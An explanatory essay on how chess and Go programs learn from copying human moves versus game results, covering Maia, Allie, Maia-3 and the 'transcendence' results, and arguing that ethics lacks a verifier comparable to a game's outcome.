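# Superhuman chess and Go from human data, and the missing verifier in ethics

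## How game programs learn: copying moves or counting wins

The strongest chess and Go programs beat every human player, and most of the recent ones contain neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers feed it examples, compare its output with a target, and adjust the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the target. In some game programs, the target is the move a person played, so the network learns to predict human moves, including mistakes. In others, the target is the result of the game, so the network learns what tends to win.

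The difference between copying moves and counting wins also matters outside games. People have written down many moral judgements, and a network can learn to predict them much as it learns to predict chess moves. Chess and Go offer some evidence about whether such a network could judge better than the people it learned from, because researchers have trained programs for these games both ways and can measure how well each one plays.

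### Positions, policies and values

A position is the complete state of a game at one moment: what is on the board and where, whose turn it is, and any history that matters under the rules. Go forbids certain repetitions, so a Go program needs some of the game's history as well as the locations of the stones. In both chess and Go, the players can see the whole position, and chance plays no part. Only the final result counts under the rules, so capturing a queen in chess is worth nothing in itself.

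Every position has a true value, which is the result that perfect play by both sides would produce. The definition works backwards from the end of the game. A finished game is worth +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In an earlier position, the best move is the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest value, and the position's value to the player to move is the negative of that number. In symbols, v*(s) = max −v*(s′), where s is the position and the maximum is over every position s′ reachable in one legal move.

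A computer with unlimited time could work out the best move in every position, but no real computer can. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and that Go has about 250 and 150. At those figures, the number of possible move sequences has 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go. Programs therefore have to estimate, and modern ones do so with two kinds of network.

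A policy network gives each legal move a probability. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, it might give 0.4 to a knight move and 0.15 to a pawn push, and divide the remaining 0.45 among the others. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, as a single number that is usually between −1 and +1. AlphaGo, which Silver and Huang's team at Google DeepMind built by combining human games with results, resigned when its estimate fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of winning.

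### Search

A program can play straight from its policy network by choosing the most likely move. Most strong programs also search, looking ahead through possible continuations before they choose. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions, with the current one at its root, by repeating the same short routine thousands of times.

In each repetition, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree. At every position, it picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average evaluation of the positions it has reached so far beyond that move. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the program has already tried it. Suppose the knight move above has P = 0.4. Its bonus is proportional to 0.4 before any visit and to 0.1 after three visits. The untried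 pawn push, with P = 0.15, then has the larger bonus, so the program will try it next unless the knight move's average evaluation is clearly better.

When the walk reaches a new position, the policy network assigns probabilities to the moves there and the value network estimates the outcome. AlphaGo averaged that estimate with the result of playing the game to the end using a faster, cruder policy. The program then uses the evaluation to update the averages for the moves along the path. After the last repetition, it plays the move it has visited most.

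The policy network thus saves the program from looking at every move, and the value network saves it from following every line to the end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) shows how much this saves. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, won a chess match against Stockfish, a conventional engine, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's roughly 70 million.

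When a line of play in the search reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the result. Otherwise, the program relies on the networks' evaluations, so a lot depends on what the networks learned from.

### The two training targets

Imitation learning trains a model to predict the choices recorded in its data, with no reward for good results. For a game, each training example pairs a position with the move a person played in it. Training raises the probability p that the network gives to that move. The penalty can be written as −log p, so it is about 2.3 if the network gave the played move a probability of 0.1, and about 0.5 if it gave 0.6. The result of the game does not affect the penalty, so where the person blundered, the network gets a low penalty by predicting the blunder. This is useful when the goal is to imitate human play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020)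 presents Maia, a chess model designed to match human moves at a chosen level of skill.

The other target is the win signal, the result of a finished game under the rules. It can train a value network directly. The network estimates a value v for a position, the game ends with the result z (+1 or −1 for the player to move), and the penalty is (z − v)². For an estimate of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 if the player wins and 2.25 if the player loses. Over millions of positions, the total penalty is lowest when the network estimates the average result correctly.

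The win signal can also train a policy network, using mathematics close to that of imitation. In AlphaGo's imitation stage, each step shifted the weights to make the recorded human move more probable. In its reinforcement stage, the program played against earlier versions of itself, and each step used the same expression for the moves it had played, multiplied by the game's result z (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Moves from won games became more probable and moves from lost games less so. This pushes down a good move in a lost game, but over many games that move will turn up in more wins than losses, so the errors average out. Silver and colleagues describe this stage as turning the policy towards winning games and away from predictive accuracy.

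In self-play, a program trains on games it plays against itself. AlphaGo did this after first learning from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

### Measuring strength

Comparing these programs requires a measure of strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

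P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. For a gap of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 comes to about 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76 per cent of the points, or roughly three games in four if there are no draws. Chess's international federation sets its ratings by a printed table, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* offers the formula as a close approximation to it. In the current regulations of FIDE (2023) the table gives 0.76 for any gap from 198 to 206 points.

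After a game, FIDE changes a player's rating by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is 20 for an established adult player rated under 2400. Such a player gains 4.8 points for beating an opponent rated 200 points lower and drops 15.2 for losing to them.

DeepMind's papers use the same curve. (The formula in the AlphaGo paper has the exponential function where the power of ten should be. But the paper equates a 230-point gap with a 79 per cent chance of winning, which fits base 10; the exponential would give 64 per cent.) But using the same curve does not put ratings on the same scale. FIDE's regulations call the scale arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to everybody in a pool would change no prediction. A rating measures how a player does against the other players in the pool, and three pools matter for game programs.

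Lichess, a free chess server, uses a different rating system called Glicko-2 and starts every player at 1500. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* says its ratings can't be compared directly with those of another server or federation. Maia's levels are based on Lichess ratings. *Maia-2* (2024) describes the original Maia as nine separate models for players rated from 1100 to 1900, and a 1900 on this scale is not equivalent to a FIDE 1900.

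DeepMind rated its Go programs in internal tournaments, at five seconds a move. It set the rating scale for AlphaGo by giving the professional Fan Hui his existing rating of 2,908. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also counted AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when rating AlphaGo Zero, because ratings from self-play alone came out unrealistically high (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

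Chess engines form the third rating pool. According to ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook*, published engine ratings are based only on games between computers. Computer Chess Index (2026), an engine-testing project, runs bots on Lichess to link its own ratings to Lichess ratings, but it warns that the two are not directly comparable. The difference between two ratings from different pools is therefore close to meaningless.

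### Superhuman play and verifiers

A program is superhuman at a game if it beats the best humans under the rules. A high rating among machines does not establish this, and neither does a win over a strong professional. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by 5 games to 0 in October 2015, but he was a 2-dan professional, and professional ranks go up to 9 dan. AlphaGo Master, a later version, met the definition in January 2017 by winning all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. Elo adds little to such a score, because under FIDE's rules a perfect result leaves the rating gap indeterminate, and the table lists it as 800 by convention.

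A chess or Go program can be superhuman, meaning it beats every living person, and still miss the best move quite often. Nobody knows the true value of most positions in either game.

A verifier is a procedure that scores an answer without relying on the judgement being trained. The rules of Go provide one, because a short program can count stones and territory at the end of a game and name the winner without judging the moves. A record of expert moves cannot verify expert judgement, because if the experts share a mistake, a network scored on matching them will do well by repeating it. A value network is not a verifier on its own either, because it is a learned judgement, and any reliability it has comes from the finished games behind it.

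### The argument about ethics

With these terms, the comparison between games and ethics becomes an argument with three premises.

1. A system that learns only to predict human choices aims at those choices, mistakes included, and can exceed its teachers only within limits.
2. Superhuman play came from correction by the result of games.
3. Ethics has no test like the result of a game, and no substitute does its work.

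Therefore, training on human moral judgements alone gives no reason to expect superhuman ethics.

The claim about copying does not rule out a program that plays better than the people it copies. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues wrote only that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on performance, even where the data are reliable. Experiments can determine how high that ceiling is.

The claim about results needs qualifying because of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. People wrote its evaluation function by hand, and it searched enormous numbers of positions. It did not learn from wins as AlphaGo did. The claim is safer if limited to programs that learn, though even there search and larger networks also contributed. Still, Deep Blue hardly copied people, since its search also worked towards checkmate, which the rules define.

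The argument depends mostly on the claim that ethics lacks a verifier. A single procedure would refute that claim if it scored moral answers accurately enough to learn from without relying on the kind of moral judgement being trained. People who think no moral judgement is more correct than any other will readily accept the claim, but for them "superhuman ethics" has no meaning. The argument is more interesting for people who think that some moral judgements are better than others and that humans sometimes get them wrong. By analogy with games, superhuman ethics would then mean judging correctly more often than the best human judges do.

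The conclusion is only that training on human moral judgements alone gives no grounds to expect superhuman ethics, not that superhuman ethics is impossible. A system might also learn from subjects that have verifiers, such as mathematics, and the premises don't settle what would carry over to ethics. The result of a game corrects the program during training, and it also lets everybody else see afterwards that the program has become better than they are. Without a verifier, a system could in principle surpass human moral judgement and leave people unable to tell its improvements from its mistakes.

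## Predicting the human move, mistakes included

One chess position is enough to show why learning to copy people means learning to copy their mistakes.

### Why the best predictor expects blunders

Suppose a position offers one good move and one tempting blunder, and nobody ever plays anything else. Of the people who reach it, 45 per cent find the good move and 55 per cent blunder. A network gives the good move probability q and the blunder 1 − q. Its average penalty over many players, known as the log loss, is

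L(q) = −0.45 ln q − 0.55 ln(1 − q).

The slope is zero only at q = 0.45, where 0.45/q = 0.55/(1 − q), and the loss there is 0.688. If the network puts 90 per cent on the good move, the loss rises to 1.314, because the penalty is now 2.303 for each of the 55 players in every hundred who blunder. At 99 per cent it is 2.537. The network with q = 0.9 would play this position better than the one with q = 0.45, but it predicts the human move less well.

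The same calculation works for any split. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each move equals the share of people who play it. More games don't change this, since they only measure the 45 per cent more precisely.

Move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's top choice is the move the human played, is a cruder score because it ignores the rest of the model's prediction. In this position, a model that predicts the blunder is right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a model that predicts the good move. No model given only the position can do better than 55 per cent.

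Knowing who is about to move helps a network predict the move. Suppose half of the players are rated around 1100 and 20 per cent of them find the good move, while the other half are rated around 1900 and 70 per cent of them find it. The overall share is still 45 per cent, but a network that receives the rating can predict 0.2 for the first group and 0.7 for the second. Its average loss drops to 0.556, and its best possible accuracy rises from 55 to 75 per cent. A good deal of the progress in predicting human chess moves since 2020 has come from giving networks this kind of information.

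### Maia: nine models for nine ratings

Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young and three colleagues released in 2020, handled ratings in the simplest way, with a separate model for each level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* describes how they took AlphaZero's network design and trained it on games between people on Lichess instead of self-play games. They sorted the games into rating bands 100 points wide, from 1100 to 1900, kept only games in which both players fell in the same band, and trained each model on 12 million games. That many self-play games is enough to take Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, from random moves to superhuman strength.

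Maia's networks also estimate who will win, but training scores their move predictions only against the move the person made. Maia predicts the most likely move from the current position and the previous six moves by each side, without searching ahead. Adding a small amount of tree search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and leaving out the previous moves lowered it by about 3 points.

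For testing, the team drew 10,000 games from each of the nine bands, or about 500,000 positions per band. They left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Each Maia model was most accurate near its own band, usually one band above it. The 1100 model did best on players in the 1200s, at 50.8 per cent. The 1900 model reached 52.9 per cent on its own band and fell to 46 per cent on players in the 1100s.

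Ordinary engines do not behave like this, even when weakened. The usual way to weaken Stockfish is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. The team tested fifteen such versions, which matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves. Every version they plotted matched strong players' moves more often than weak players', and the strongest versions were the best predictors at almost every level, even for players they would easily beat. The team also tested Leela networks from different points in its self-play training. The early, weak ones did worst, the strongest matched 46 per cent of moves, and an intermediate one matched 40 per cent whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

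The best engine is also the best predictor of a beginner's moves, probably because beginners make plenty of good moves, such as recapturing a piece, that a strong engine also finds. A shallow search makes mistakes in places where people don't. The Maia Chess project's *Introducing Maia* (2020) describes weakened Stockfish as ordinary Stockfish play with a lot of noise added.

The same account concludes that weaker players' mistakes have a pattern. If they played good moves with random blunders mixed in, no model could have captured how an 1100-rated player plays. In one position from the project's examples, White can push a pawn to attack the queen, which looks strong but throws away most of White's advantage, or make a capture that opens the queenside decisively. The Maia models for players rated 1100 to 1400 predict the pawn push, which White played, while the models for 1500 to 1900 predict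 the capture.

Maia predicts the exact move about 25 per cent of the time even when that move is a terrible blunder. A random guess would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, since a typical position has about 35 legal moves. Maia fails to predict the other three quarters of these blunders, so there may well be a lot of noise in them too. But the model does learn to reproduce mistakes that most players at a given level share.

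### Predicting whether a blunder is coming

The Maia team also tried to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, without predicting the move itself. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and estimated that chance by converting Stockfish's evaluations into the win rates of Lichess players. The training data held 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had 9 million of each, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

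A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 56.4 per cent from the board alone. A network modelled on AlphaZero's scored 67.7 per cent from the board, and 71.7 per cent when the team added facts such as the players' ratings, the time left on the clocks and Stockfish's evaluation of the position. The team then took positions that had come up more than ten times and tried to predict whether more than 10 per cent of players had gone wrong in them. The best network was right for 76.9 per cent of these positions. The team suggests this task is easier because grouping many decisions averages out some of the noise.

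A network can learn to predict human moves from a record of those moves alone. To learn which moves were blunders, it also needs labels from a stronger player than the people in the record, such as Stockfish in chess. A record of moral judgements doesn't show which judgements were mistaken unless someone labels them, and labelling them requires further moral judgements.

### One model, with the rating as an input

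Nine separate models can make inconsistent predictions. The model for 1300 might predict the correct move where the model for 1400 predicts a mistake and the model for 1500 predicts the correct move again, although real players seldom improve that way. *Maia-2* replaces the nine with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. In its team's tests, the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 1 per cent of positions for the original Maia models and 27 per cent for Maia-2. Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's prediction in up to 22 per cent of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6 per cent.

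On the original Maia test games, Maia-2 averaged 53.3 per cent accuracy across skill groups, against 51.4 for the best single Maia model. Its log loss improved more clearly. The team reports this as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the log loss. Perplexity fell from 4.67 for the best earlier Maia model to 4.07 for Maia-2, which means Maia-2 was still about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely moves.

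Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced, treats a chess game like a sentence. It uses the kind of network that powers language models, with moves in place of words, and learned from 91 million blitz games played on Lichess in 2022. For each move, it trains on the sum

−ln p + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − z)²,

where p is the probability it gave to the human's move, t̂ and t are the predicted and actual thinking times, and v̂ and z are the predicted and actual results of the game. Allie's predicted thinking times correlate with the real ones at 0.70. Resigning counts as another possible move, and Allie resigned in 86.4 per cent of the positions where the human did and in 0.1 per cent of those where the human played on.

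The most accurate of these models is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. It takes in the 64 squares of the board, the seven previous positions and both players' ratings. During training, the network learns one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for 5000. It represents any real rating as a weighted mixture of the two, so a player rated 2500 gets half of each. The team also balanced the training games so that every skill level counted equally. The same network design, trained on Leela's self-play games instead of human ones, produced Leela-CF, a far stronger player.

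Monroe and colleagues compared the models on the test set Zhang's team had built, which has 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest of the nine models) | 92 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 | 57.1% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Maia-2, which learned from Rapid games, a slower format. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not known to have been trained specifically for chess, scored 53.7 per cent on the same positions when Zhang and colleagues gave it the games as text.

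Because the rating is just an input, researchers can change it without changing the position or the network's weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised it from 700 to 2500 in positions where a player could attack the king and queen with one move. In each position, he picked out the most likely move that left a piece where it could be captured for free. As the rating rose, the probability of that move fell by more than half when the piece was a pawn, knight or rook, and by a third when it was a bishop. Maia-3 therefore contains what it needs to avoid many of these blunders, and it still predicts them when the rating is low, as it should.

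### Why accuracy stays far below 100 per cent

A score of 57 per cent is low compared with what networks achieve at recognising images, because a chess position may have several moves that people regularly play, while an image of a cat has one right label. The Maia-2 team points out that even one person won't always choose the same move in the same position. In the position with the tempting blunder, even a perfect model of the players as a group scores only 55 per cent.

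Monroe and colleagues attribute prediction errors to randomness in human play, which no model can remove, and to the model's own shortcomings, which a better model could reduce. They suggest that weaker players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent however good the model gets, whereas strong players are more consistent but harder to follow, which leaves more room for improvement. Their experiments fit this explanation. A larger network helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones, and Maia-3's gains over earlier models that don't search were largest at very high ratings, up to about 5 points.

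How much of human play looks random depends on the information the model has. In the experiments with the smallest Maia-3 network, adding the previous seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent, mostly for weaker players, perhaps because earlier moves contain information about the player. Maia Chess reports that continuing to train a Maia model on a single player's games raised accuracy to as much as 65 per cent for some players, so some of the apparent randomness came from differences between players.

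Models seem to need calculation to predict the strongest players' moves. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) took the 16 most likely moves according to a smaller version of Maia-3, scored each with Stockfish, and trained a small extra network to adjust the probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Below 2800, the engine's scores made little difference. A version with the same extra training but no engine scores barely improved on Maia-3, so the gain came from the search and not from more data. Strong players work out what happens after a move, and a model that doesn't look ahead can fail to predict the moves they choose as a result.

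This also explains why search made Maia worse at predicting human moves and Allie slightly better. Search pulls a model towards good moves, but players rated 1300 often play bad ones, so it helps more in predicting experts. Allie's gain appeared only at ratings of 2300 and above.

Carlson also found that, before he filtered the Lichess games, at least three quarters of the positions at ratings above 3000 came from accounts that were openly engines or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Any accuracy figure for that range from unfiltered games may partly measure how well one program predicts another.

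### Go players by rank and by year

Go has a similar model. KataGo, an open-source Go program that normally plays to win, added a network in version 1.15.0 that predicts human moves. According to the release notes, the network learned from a large number of human games. The developers cautioned that they had not yet experimented with it much. *KataGo v1.15.x*, the announcement on a Go forum, says users can choose the rank of player to imitate, or choose a year as far back as 1800 and get the professional play of that time.

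KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests some uses for a network that predicts human moves. Suppose a student makes two equally bad mistakes. If the network predicts that even somewhat stronger players would probably make one of them too, but that players of the student's own rank usually avoid the other, a teaching program can focus on the second. The network can also predict how people play in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones.

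The developers have also combined the human network with search. The notes to KataGo version 1.15.3 describe example settings that give very strong play, "possibly mildly-superhuman", while keeping some human style. That strength comes only partly from the human network, because the program also uses KataGo's usual network and search. When Carlson repeated his experiment in Go, with KataGo's human network in place of Maia-3, search improved the log loss for professional moves by about 2 per cent, in games from both 2014–15 and 2025, but made almost no difference for amateurs.

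The year setting makes it especially clear that the model is meant to predict human moves, including mistakes. Professionals have changed their minds about many openings since 1800, so a network set to that year does its job when it predicts an opening that later players abandoned. A model of moral judgement set to 1800 would likewise do its job by predicting approval of things that most people now condemn.

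### What a perfect score would mean

A model that predicts people is good to the extent that it plays like them. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie by this standard, with 2,412 people on Lichess playing 7,483 games against versions of Allie and Maia. A bot that matched its opponents' strength perfectly would score 50 per cent against players of every rating. Allie without search was about level with players rated below 2100, but it scored only 11.1 per cent against those above 2400, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points. When Allie searched, and searched more in positions where a human would think longer, its strength came within 49 Elo points of its opponents' on average. This version does not purely imitate people, however, because its search relies on estimates of who will win, which it learned from the results of human games.

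So a copy can play worse than the players it learned from, particularly the strong ones. If it copied players rated 1500 perfectly and chose its moves in proportion to its probabilities, it would lose its queen as often as they do and be rated about 1500 itself. The Maia bots play somewhat above their training ratings, though, because they always play their most probable move. Lowering the log loss brings a model closer to the level of the players it copies but does not make it better than them, and a model of weak players can become a more accurate copy by blundering more.

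The penalty also discourages new ideas. Suppose the position with the tempting blunder contains a brilliant third move that nobody in the data has ever played. If a network that had the right probabilities moves 10 per cent of the total to this move, its loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, from 0.688 to 0.793. The loss would rise by the same amount if the move were terrible, because the data don't distinguish between a move that nobody thought of and a move that everybody rejected. Similarly, a network trained this way on recorded moral judgements would have the same increase in loss if it moved 10 per cent of its probability to a judgement that nobody in its data had made, whether that judgement was a mistake or an improvement.

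## How copying can beat the players it copies

Maia 1100, which always plays the move it gives the highest probability, is stronger than the 1100-rated players whose games it learned from. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a post on the Lichess website by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, compares it to a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The model still makes plenty of human-like blunders.

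When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie against people on Lichess, they also tested the Maia models, always using the one closest to the opponent's rating. Against players rated 1100, Maia performed like a player rated 1251, taking about 70 per cent of the points. Allie performed at 1134 when it chose moves at random in proportion to the probabilities it gave them. The programs differ in other ways too, so the method of choosing moves may not explain the whole gap.

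Always playing the most likely move is like taking a vote among the players in the data who faced similar positions. The most common move wins, even without a majority. When the players' mistakes are spread over several different moves, no single mistake gets many votes, so a good move can win and the copy can play better than the players it learned from. This is called the majority-vote effect.

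### When the vote helps and when it hurts

In a hypothetical example, two positions each have one good move. Players who make the good move score 0.6 on average, and those who make any other move average 0.3.

In the first position, 40 per cent of players play the good move, and 30 per cent make each of two mistakes. A model that learns these proportions and samples from them scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, the same as the players' average. A model that always plays the most common move plays the good one every time and scores 0.60.

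In the second position, 35 per cent of players find the good move and the other 65 per cent all make the same mistake. Sampling from their moves gives an average score of 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.405. The most common move is now the mistake, so a model that always plays it scores 0.30, which is worse than the average player.

The two groups of players are about equally good, at 0.42 and 0.405. The vote helps the first group and hurts the second because the good move wins only if it is more popular than the most popular mistake. In the second position, the good move would have won with 35 per cent of the vote if the other players had split evenly between three mistakes, with about 22 per cent each.

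A model can also do something between sampling and always taking the top choice, by using a temperature, τ. It raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as τ falls towards 0 the probability of the most likely move approaches 1.

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes: chance of the good move | Score | Shared mistake: chance of the good move | Score |
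|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.420 | 35% | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.441 | 22% | 0.367 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.570 | 0.2% | 0.301 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.600 | 0% | 0.300 |

Human games contain positions of the second kind. In one, the Maia models for ratings from 1100 to 1400 all predict a pawn push that loses most of White's advantage. A program that always plays the top choice of one of these models will make that push every time, though some of the players the model learned from would have avoided it.

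### What low temperature can and cannot do

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the general conditions under which a copy beats its teachers. (This is Edwin Zhang. The first author of the Allie paper is Yiming Zhang.) They imagine k teachers, where teacher i, facing position x, plays move y with probability fᵢ(y|x). A reward r(x, y) scores each move, and R(f) is the average reward that a player f earns over a set of test positions. A model f̂ achieves transcendence if

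R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

where the maximum is over all the teachers. Beating the average teacher isn't enough, because the model has to beat the best one.

The first result is negative. Suppose the model has unlimited data, can represent any function, and learns from examples in which each teacher is equally likely to have chosen the move. The log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the data, so the model becomes the average of its teachers:

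f̂ = (f₁ + … + f_k)/k.

The average reward is linear in the probabilities, so R(f̂) is the average of R(f₁), …, R(f_k), which can't exceed the largest of them. If three teachers earn 0.40, 0.45 and 0.56, a model that samples from their mixture earns 0.47, which is more than two of the teachers but less than the best one.

This proof covers a fixed set of positions. In a real game, a player's moves affect which positions come next, so the result applies to ratings only approximately. The proof also assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the move in every position. If teachers supply more examples in positions where they are strong, sampling alone can beat them all.

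The second result concerns temperature. As τ approaches 0, the model's average reward approaches that of a model that always plays its top choice. If the top-choice model beats the best teacher, so does the model at every low enough temperature. If the top-choice model doesn't, there is no such guarantee, and in the position with the shared mistake a lower temperature makes things worse. (The formula printed in the paper applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, which would alter them even at τ = 1. The difference disappears as τ approaches 0, and the proof relies only on that limit.)

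Zhang and colleagues then prove that always choosing the most common move outperforms the teachers in two idealised cases. In one, a single teacher plays a random legal move with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, the teacher plays the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 and each of the others with probability 0.03. A model that takes the most common move therefore always finds the best one, although the teacher usually misses it. This shows that a majority vote can improve play even when all the votes come from one player.

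The other case has several specialists. If there are five, each playing perfectly in a different fifth of all positions and at random in the rest, then with 30 legal moves the mixture gives the best move a probability of 0.2 + 0.8/30, or about 0.23, and every other move about 0.03. The most probable move is therefore the best one in every position, even though no specialist plays perfectly everywhere. Both proofs depend on the mistakes being random. If the four specialists playing outside their field all made the same wrong move, that move would have a probability of 0.8 and would be the top choice.

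Pooling can help even when each player's most common move is a mistake. Suppose two players each find the good move 45 per cent of the time. The first makes one particular mistake the other 55 per cent of the time, and the second makes a different one. If their games are pooled in equal numbers, the good move becomes the most common at 45 per cent, while each mistake falls to 27.5 per cent.

### Chess models trained on weak players

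To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 50 million weights each. They called these models ChessFormers. Chessformer, the network design that Monroe and colleagues used for Maia-3 in 2026, is unrelated. The data came from about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500.

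The models learned from the text of the games, one character at a time, without a board, rules or ratings. The text included each game's result, but in the usual notation the result comes after the last move, and training did not reward moves that led to wins.

To rate the models, the team first had three levels of Stockfish play several hundred games against Maia bots on Lichess, which gave the levels ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model then played 100 games against each level. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

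At temperature 0.001, where a model almost always plays its top choice, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500, the rating Lichess gives newcomers. The paper's text also gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Even that is 450 points above the best players in its data, which corresponds to an expected score of 93 per cent on the Elo curve. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature. These ratings are estimates from games against engines, which make different mistakes from people, so the models might do somewhat better or worse against the players they copied.

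The improvement came from a small share of the moves. For each move that ChessFormer 1000 made in 100 games at the lowest temperature against the weakest Stockfish, the researchers drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and compared Stockfish's estimates of the winning chances. The average was 37.8 per cent for the alternatives and just under 40 per cent for the moves played. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions, but in a few it added more than 5 percentage points. This fits the committee explanation, since a weak player may make reasonable moves for much of a game and then lose it with one blunder that most players of the same strength would have avoided.

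Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model did not improve because its data were not diverse enough. They took positions that had come up more than 100 times in a million games from each dataset and measured how evenly players' choices were spread over the legal moves. Choices were spread most evenly in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least evenly in the games of those rated up to 1500. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with noise added, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 with noise added.

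The explanation is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for it. The measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions seldom recur, and a wide spread of moves may include several good ones as well as mistakes. The models may instead have shared a ceiling near 1500, whatever the cap on their data, because all three were the same size and played from text alone. Two models with different caps both finished at about that level, which fits either explanation.

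The team also ran two smaller tests outside chess. In the first, five simulated teachers sorted random data into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the true rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best teacher when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. In the second, lower temperatures improved the answers that language models of different sizes gave to questions about Wikipedia articles.

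The team writes that the effect gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert, and describes it as "just denoising of errors". A model's top choice is, after all, the move that players made most often.

The gain from always playing the model's top move seems to shrink as the players it copies get stronger. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set Allie to play at a 2500 rating and tested it against opponents rated about 2500. It performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves and at 2260 when it always played the top one, about 120 points better but still well short of the players it was meant to match. With search, it reached 2528.

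Copying stronger players doesn't by itself produce a much stronger model. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a transformer on about a billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or higher. Always playing its top legal move without search, the model reached 1837 on a scale set by a weakened Stockfish. Further training on games between players rated 2200 or higher raised its rating to only 1890. This scale differs from Lichess's, so the model's ratings can't be compared with the players', but a 53-point gain is small when the minimum player rating rose by 400. A network without search can play much better if its training targets come from an engine. Badanin cites one that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895.

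### Experts who speak up where they know more

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to mistakes that people share. They note that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, so a majority vote can't always help. They distinguish three ways a model can beat the people it learns from, and removing scattered errors is only one of them.

They tested all three in an artificial world where they knew every right answer. They kept the structure of a large collection of real facts but gave everything in it fictional names, so that a language model could not have met the facts before. Simulated experts, each with a mixture of true and false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world, and the team trained GPT-2, a small language model, on those paragraphs.

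In one test, 100 experts were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, and their errors were scattered. The model completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. So few correct beliefs are enough because the wrong ones are spread over many different answers, so the correct answer can still be the most common.

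A model can also beat its teachers through what the team calls skill selection, which works if people say more about the subjects they know. Suppose 90 people share a misconception and 10 know the truth. If everybody writes one sentence on the subject, the misconception outnumbers the truth 90 to 10, but if the 10 write twenty sentences each, the truth outnumbers the misconception 200 to 90. In the experiment, each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts and wrote mostly about those, and with enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate.

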